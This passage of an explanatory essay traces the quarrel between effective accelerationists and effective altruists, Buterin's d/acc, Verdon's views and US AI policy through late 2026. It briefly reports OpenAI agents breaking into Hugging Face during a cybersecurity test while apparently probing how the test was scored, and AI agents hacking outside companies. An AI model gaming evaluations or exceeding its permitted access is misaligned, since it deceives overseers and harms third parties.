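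Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, has explained why that number matters so much. He reasons that the benefits of faster AI far outweigh the risk if it is one in 1,000 or less, but that carrying on as before would be "completely crazy" if it is one in two. He roughly places himself between 1 and 10 per cent, a range in which he thinks it is unclear what to do.

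Effective altruists who worried about AI wanted the government to regulate attempts to build AGI. Most accelerationists were libertarians who thought regulation would delay the benefits and that a free market would handle any danger better.

This led to a third dispute, over whether companies should publish their most advanced models for anyone to run and modify. Accelerationists said they should, arguing that the best protection against one dangerous AGI would be a thousand good ones. Torres compares this argument to the National Rifle Association's line about good guys with guns. People who expect a badly designed AGI to kill everyone would see publishing the models as close to the worst possible policy, because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it.

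Disagreements like these shape laws. e/acc also chose EA as its opponent. It took its name from EA, and Verdon repeatedly called EA a "death cult", so a reporter who described e/acc as EA's enemy was repeating what the movement said about itself. The description is less fair to effective altruists, many of whom had no part in the dispute. Torres suggests calling those who did "longtermists", a term for people who give great weight to the welfare of future generations.

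The camps also differed greatly in size. EA had foundations, billionaire donors and a research field. Malcolm Collins, a leader of the pronatalist movement, which wants people to have more children, looked for allies in e/acc. He told Dodds that he found no conferences or foundations, only people on the internet. But e/acc's Twitter Spaces grew from fewer than ten listeners to as many as 10,000, according to The Free Press.

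### A family dispute?

Torres argues that these disagreements are small, calling the quarrel a "family dispute" and placing e/acc and longtermism about an inch apart on a five-foot map of ideologies. Both want humanity or its successors to settle the galaxy, both welcome minds that run on machines, and both think the loss of all consciousness would be the worst possible outcome. Verdon measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Toby Ord, a co-founder of EA, has proposed adding a fourth level for the whole universe. Shear, briefly OpenAI's chief executive, described himself as a doomer who was "basically e/acc on literally everything except" human-level AI.

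The two sides do resemble each other, which explains some of the bitterness, but the resemblance is in what they want for a future thousands or millions of years away. Two people can want the same galactic civilisation while one thinks the next few AI models could kill everyone alive and the other thinks the idea is a fairy tale. That difference matters more than everything they share for anyone deciding what to do about AI this decade.

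Torres also treats the two camps as part of a larger bundle of ideologies, which Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru named TESCREAL, after transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and four others. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* grants that the idea can help confused outsiders, but objects that Torres writes as if everyone who holds one of these views holds them all.

Torres's stronger point, made to Dodds, is that the two-camp story omits the questions AI ethicists ask about bias, discrimination and environmental damage. A reader who followed the story that winter could learn a lot about extinction without learning anything about the software judges use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

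Journalists who wrote only about the clash of philosophies missed the broader views of some people in the camps. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who believes humanity faces extinction, told Dodds that people should demand fairness from AI now and apply the same standard to its catastrophic risks, and that a representative set of people should be able to refuse those risks. Davidov, who favours acceleration, worried about clerical workers in Pakistan and Indonesia.

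Hendrycks expected competition between companies to matter more than any philosophy. He thought e/acc mostly comforted well-paid researchers who are automating other people's jobs, by letting them see themselves as heroes in "a cosmic story". The outcome of the board crisis supports his view of competition. But he may go too far, because companies compete within rules, and the camps were arguing over what those rules should be.

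### Buterin's third position

In late November 2023, while people were still arguing over OpenAI, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin published a 10,000-word essay called "My techno-optimism". Fortune (2023) presented it as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. The essay proposed d/acc, which favours speeding up defensive and decentralising technologies in particular.

Buterin explained the idea with three versions of a cartoon, which he described again in a 2024 interview with Wiblin. In the accelerationist version, a bear chases a boy along a single road to a bright castle, and the boy dies if he slows down. In the anti-technology version, there is no bear, and the road ahead leads to a dark castle. Buterin's own version has both the bear and a fork in the road with a castle at each end, so the boy has to keep moving, but it matters which way he goes.

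He agreed with accelerationists that delaying most technology leads to avoidable deaths, but shared their opponents' view that AI may be an exception, because it could be more like a new species that replaces a weaker one than like the printing press. In 2023 he put the chance of a terrible outcome such as extinction at around 10 per cent.

Buterin also argued against the hope that many competing AIs would keep one another in check. Suppose one AI is twice as powerful as another. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, the stronger one stays twice as powerful. But if more powerful AIs also improve at a faster percentage rate, the gap widens. For example, if each grows in proportion to the square of its power, then by the time the weaker has gone from 1 to about 1.7, the stronger has gone from 2 to 10 and is about six times as powerful. He thought a world with many AIs would be healthier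 than one with a single central AI, but feared it might not last.

People on both sides liked Buterin's essay. Wiblin believed it was the only thing that both Andreessen and an account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes had ever shared approvingly. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, praised it for combining ideas that people often think conflict. Buterin said both sides liked it because he took seriously both the fear of an AI-backed world dictatorship and the fear of extinction. Unchained reported that he accused both sides of having too many plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power".

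Wiblin wondered whether trust in authority was the real source of the quarrel. He said he had grown up in Australia under a fairly benevolent government, and Buterin replied that he was from "Mother Russia". Distrust of authority may explain why proposals for central control of AI made accelerationists so angry. It can't be the whole explanation, since Verdon's near-zero estimate is a claim about AI, and whether it is correct doesn't depend on the government.

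Wiblin also put to Buterin the cynical view that everyone liked the essay because it avoided choosing a side. Buterin answered that policy has more than one dimension, and that people who want to build quickly can still choose what to build. This is true but leaves open what to do if AGI arrives before the defences are ready, and he admitted that his list of defensive technologies would be of little use if AGI were only five years away. His follow-up essay in January 2025 dealt with this more directly, with two proposals that a movement that wants no guardrails could not accept. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025), these were legal liability for those who develop, deploy and use AI, and a "soft pause" built into hardware that could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent.

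## The movement and the quarrel from 2024 to December 2026

### Verdon under his own name

On 29 December 2023, 19 days after Roose's article appeared, Guillaume Verdon gave a long interview to the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman introduced him as one man with two identities, which a "doxxing article" in Forbes had merged (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). Verdon has kept both identities. He has debated AI safety advocates under his legal name, and interviewers still call him Beff.

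His company, Extropic, stayed with thermodynamic hardware, and by 2025 it was developing a chip built from probabilistic bits. An ordinary bit holds a 0 or a 1 until the circuit changes it, and designers treat random electrical noise as a nuisance. A probabilistic bit uses that noise to flicker between 0 and 1, and engineers can set the share of time it spends at each, such as 70 per cent at 1. Some AI methods consist largely of drawing random samples, which an ordinary chip has to simulate with arithmetic. Hardware that is already random might use much less energy to draw them.

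Verdon explained his current views at length in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a July 2026 episode of the physicist Stephen Hsu's podcast Manifold. The two recorded it during the Manifest conference at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue where the AI safety community gathers. Hsu was on Verdon's side and joked that they had barricaded the door against "an army of doomers". Verdon said he had come to argue with the doomers and have them challenge him.

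He told Hsu that people who dwell on AI doom make it more likely. He called this "hyperstition", a belief that helps bring about what it describes. His example was researchers who fear bioweapons, study dangerous viruses and then let one escape. That can happen, and it is a good reason to be careful about such research, but people who worried about crashes also made aeroplanes safer. Later in the interview, Verdon warned that a society that had slowed its technology might persuade itself that asteroids weren't worth thinking about, and then be wiped out by one. He could reply that people's beliefs can affect AI, because people build it, but can't affect asteroids. He would still have to show that worrying about AI leads people to build it badly.

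Hsu also raised with Verdon the objection that selection improves nothing if one experiment destroys everyone. He suggested that doomers would accept as much variance as they could get if someone reduced the risk of the very worst outcomes. Verdon answered that "you can't make that trade", because disruptive innovations also come from the extremes.

The problem with this is that reducing variance need not lower the best possible outcome. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to return −100, 0 or +100. The average is 0 and the variance is about 6,667. If the −100 is replaced with a 0, the variance falls to about 2,222 and the average rises to about 33, but the best outcome is still +100. Verdon would have a stronger argument if he said that regulators can't tell in advance which projects will lead to the best outcomes and which to the worst, which is roughly what he and Bayeslord wrote in 2022.

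Hsu and Verdon then argued against any control of AI. They said that if most countries stopped developing it and Singapore carried on, Singapore would win. In their view, only a world government could therefore stop AI, and whoever ran it would control everyone else. Verdon added that such a government would attract people who want power and would have to police "every ounce of compute". He said he would rather die than see it happen.

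The first step, like Dylan Dean's 2023 argument for staying ahead of China, rests on the unsupported assumption that the winner can control its AI. The second step leaves out treaties, which have limited nuclear testing without a world government. Still, Verdon has a point about enforcement, since computer chips are easier to hide than nuclear explosions.

Verdon now thinks the greatest danger is a large gap in AI power between one company or country and the rest. He accused Anthropic of trying to build a "singleton", a single AI that dominates all others. He called its chief executive, Dario Amodei, a good person but feared that someone worse would take over the company. His view is fairly close to that of Vitalik Buterin, the author of d/acc, whom he debated in April 2026 on a podcast from Andreessen's firm, a16z. The firm's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) lists concentrated power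 among their subjects, along with whether anyone can or should steer AI. Verdon wants to spread AI as widely as possible, mainly through open-source models, though he admits that this remedy is imperfect.

Verdon also told Hsu that doomers imagine machines as greedy, suspicious humans. He said current models start up, do some work from notes and shut down, with "little to no interest in self-persistence". That same July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Verdon may therefore be right about today's models, but they can do damage even if they have no interest in surviving.

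### From a Twitter label to government policy

In 2024, some people who had put e/acc in their profiles, or whom journalists had called e/acc, turned to presidential politics. Andreessen and Elon Musk backed Donald Trump. Business Insider's *Silicon Valley's Trump boosters celebrate* (2024) quotes another supporter, the venture capitalist Keith Rabois, on the morning after the election: "Warned you for months: Landslide." One enthusiast told a reporter that the winners believed in "a glorious, sci-fi future of colonizing Mars and controlling the weather".

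That last quotation comes from an article in the Anchorage Daily News (2024), which also describes a much larger group of technology leaders who had not endorsed Trump but disliked President Biden's approach to regulation. They especially disliked Lina Khan, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, who had made it harder for large companies to buy start-ups. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the cloud storage company Box, had campaigned for Kamala Harris. Business Insider reported that Levie congratulated Trump even before he had officially won, and wrote that America could "keep accelerating with the right policies". Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga, used the phrase "effective accelerationism" in his reaction. Levie wanted less red tape, which does not require accepting the movement's ideas about entropy or the future of consciousness.

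On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order requiring AI companies to test their models for safety and share the results with the government. Three days later he issued a new order called "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts these events and adds that in June the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute.

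In July 2025 Trump signed an AI Action Plan at a Washington event co-hosted by the podcast All-In. One of the podcast's hosts was David Sacks, the investor who had wanted a board with "skin in the game" at OpenAI and was now Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Goldman (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, called the day "a victory lap" for accelerationists. She named Sacks as their leader in Washington, alongside the White House officials Sriram Krishnan and Michael Kratsios, and traced their outlook to Andreessen's 2023 manifesto. In her account, the accelerationists had almost entirely displaced both people who worked on algorithmic fairness and people who worried about extinction.

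Goldman was describing a policy, and she did not report that any of the three called himself e/acc. The policy also differed from the movement's theory in important ways. The plan's supporters wanted America to reach superintelligence before China, while Verdon fears a contest between national AIs and wants governments and AI laboratories kept apart. Sacks and his allies also wanted federal rules to override state laws that burden AI companies. The Revolving Door Project, a critic of the administration, finds this aim in both the Action Plan and a second framework from March 2026. In their 2022 notes, Jezos and Bayeslord had imagined an archipelago of small governments trying different things. Fifty states with different AI laws are much closer to that than a single federal rule is, even if some of the laws are bad.

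Trump's own reasons seem to have been simpler. Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* cites an administration official who said the president became more interested when he saw that AI companies could spend far more than the $5 billion or $10 billion a large car company might promise to invest. This is one official's account, but it fits what followed better than a conversion to accelerationism does, because someone who likes AI for the investment has no particular reason to leave AI companies alone.

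In 2025, Emanuel Maiberg made the first complaint that accelerationists had chosen the wrong president. His 404 Media article, *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, turned the movement's insult, "decel", against its own candidate. Techmeme's *In backing Trump, effective accelerationists like Musk and Andreessen got a "Decel-in-Chief"* summarises the charge that Trump had set off a brain drain and imposed tariffs that hurt technology companies. The complaint had nothing to do with AI regulation, but if faster progress depends on scientists and imported parts, a president can slow it without regulating AI models. Maiberg's headline fits Andreessen better than Musk, since Musk later joined the calls to slow AI down.

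Industry money did not settle the dispute in Congress or the states either. The industry put $100 million into a campaign fund called Leading the Future, whose first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who sponsored a bill requiring new AI safety standards. According to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Bores was far from being the front-runner in his congressional primary, and the attack boosted his campaign.

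### The government starts holding models back

The administration's approach changed in spring 2026 because of Anthropic's model Mythos. Anthropic had given about 50 companies a preview, and the model proved so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that officials considered it a national security risk. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to 120 companies. By early May, officials were discussing a formal government review of new models before release, which was close to the Biden policy that Trump had revoked. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models.

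Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, took this as a sign of "accelerationists' declining influence". Sacks had just left his post for the president's council of science advisers. The move hardly ended his influence, since by the Revolving Door Project's count, executives or venture capitalists with large AI investments held 12 of the council's 13 seats.

In June, Trump signed an order for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would show the government their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what technology may go abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions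 About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system.

A government order taking AI models off the market is a very clear example of what e/acc opposed, but Verdon blamed the company. He told Hsu that Anthropic had trained a model for cybersecurity because it was obsessed with bad outcomes, and that "they kind of did this to themselves". His view is consistent with his theory about hyperstition, but it is lenient toward the officials, given that he and Bayeslord had once argued that regulators understand too little to intervene in anything so complicated.

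### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

Hostility to effective altruism outlasted the e/acc label. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, responded with a post accusing the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and trying to strong-arm the military. *Department of War*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces his text, which includes the phrase "defective altruism".

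By May the suspicion extended to Trump's own supporters. Amy Kremer, who had long campaigned for him, led a group called Humans First that asked for careful regulation of AI. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asked whether she was the "witting or unwitting conservative face" of something effective altruists had started.

The main campaign came in September. After AI agents hacked outside companies in several incidents, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk all called for slower development. *Trump and JD Vance Trash Tech CEOs’ Call for AI Guardrails* (Olmsted, 2026) quotes Trump's alternative, a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". An X account linked to the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's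 new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) collected the other attacks of that week. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, said the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, and Sacks spoke again of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks had used that phrase since at least November 2025, when Roytburg (2025) reported his claim that billionaire effective altruists were behind a $1 billion plot to make people distrust AI.

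*Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) treated the posts as a deliberate effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. A memo that circulated in the White House the following week supports that reading. Its author, a political adviser to Trump who did not work in the White House, wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families". Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained the memo, report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that it names Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the movement's network.

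There is some basis for this. Effective altruists have spent heavily on AI safety, and many of Anthropic's early staff and funders had ties to them. But both Amodeis say they are not members, and Anthropic is not the only company with such connections, since a foundation linked to effective altruism reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Membership also cannot explain why Altman and Musk wanted to slow down. The Free Press had called Altman the "poster boy" of e/acc in 2023.

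The complaint against effective altruists had also changed since the board crisis. Jezos had accused them of infiltrating companies to stop progress, while the memo's author accused them of caring about foreigners, animals, future people and "possible machine minds" more than about Americans. Verdon, the founder of e/acc, is at least as open to the charge about machine minds as any effective altruist. He told Hsu that people need a "substrate-agnostic" morality, one that doesn't depend on whether a mind runs on cells or silicon, and that human culture should make room for machines to persist. A White House that objected to valuing digital minds would not have his support on that point.

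According to Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, opponents of regulation were attacking EA to discredit a wider public anxiety before it turned into law. If so, the attacks had not worked by late September. She cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The poll shows that the worry extends far beyond EA, which few Americans could have described, but it can't show that the attacks made people more worried.

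In a hostile essay, *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) points to the public share offering of Musk's company SpaceX in June 2026. In her account, a major part of the pitch to investors was that the industry would soon create AGI or something beyond it. She argues that the beliefs behind this pitch, including a moral imperative to develop AGI as fast as possible, are no longer confined to the fringes of the industry. Investors may have bought the shares without accepting any moral imperative, though.

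### Guardrails, limits and a six-week delay

Trump took both sides on AI risk and regulation in the autumn. On 14 September he told Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that the whole thing was a hoax. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, November 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*).

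These statements are easier to reconcile if he objects to binding rules but not to intervention. The June order against Anthropic required no new law. But a company may find a government that decides case by case harder to deal with than one that publishes its rules.

The heads of the two leading laboratories went further on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its filters against misuse. Smaller experiments continued during the delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

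On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, whom OpenAI's staff had fought to bring back in 2023, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that the two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Their position contrasts sharply with "accelerate or die", the slogan on the banner at the party after OpenAI's developer conference three years earlier.

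OpenAI suggested basing such a limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a cap on it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks instead of by predicting text. He still published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate.
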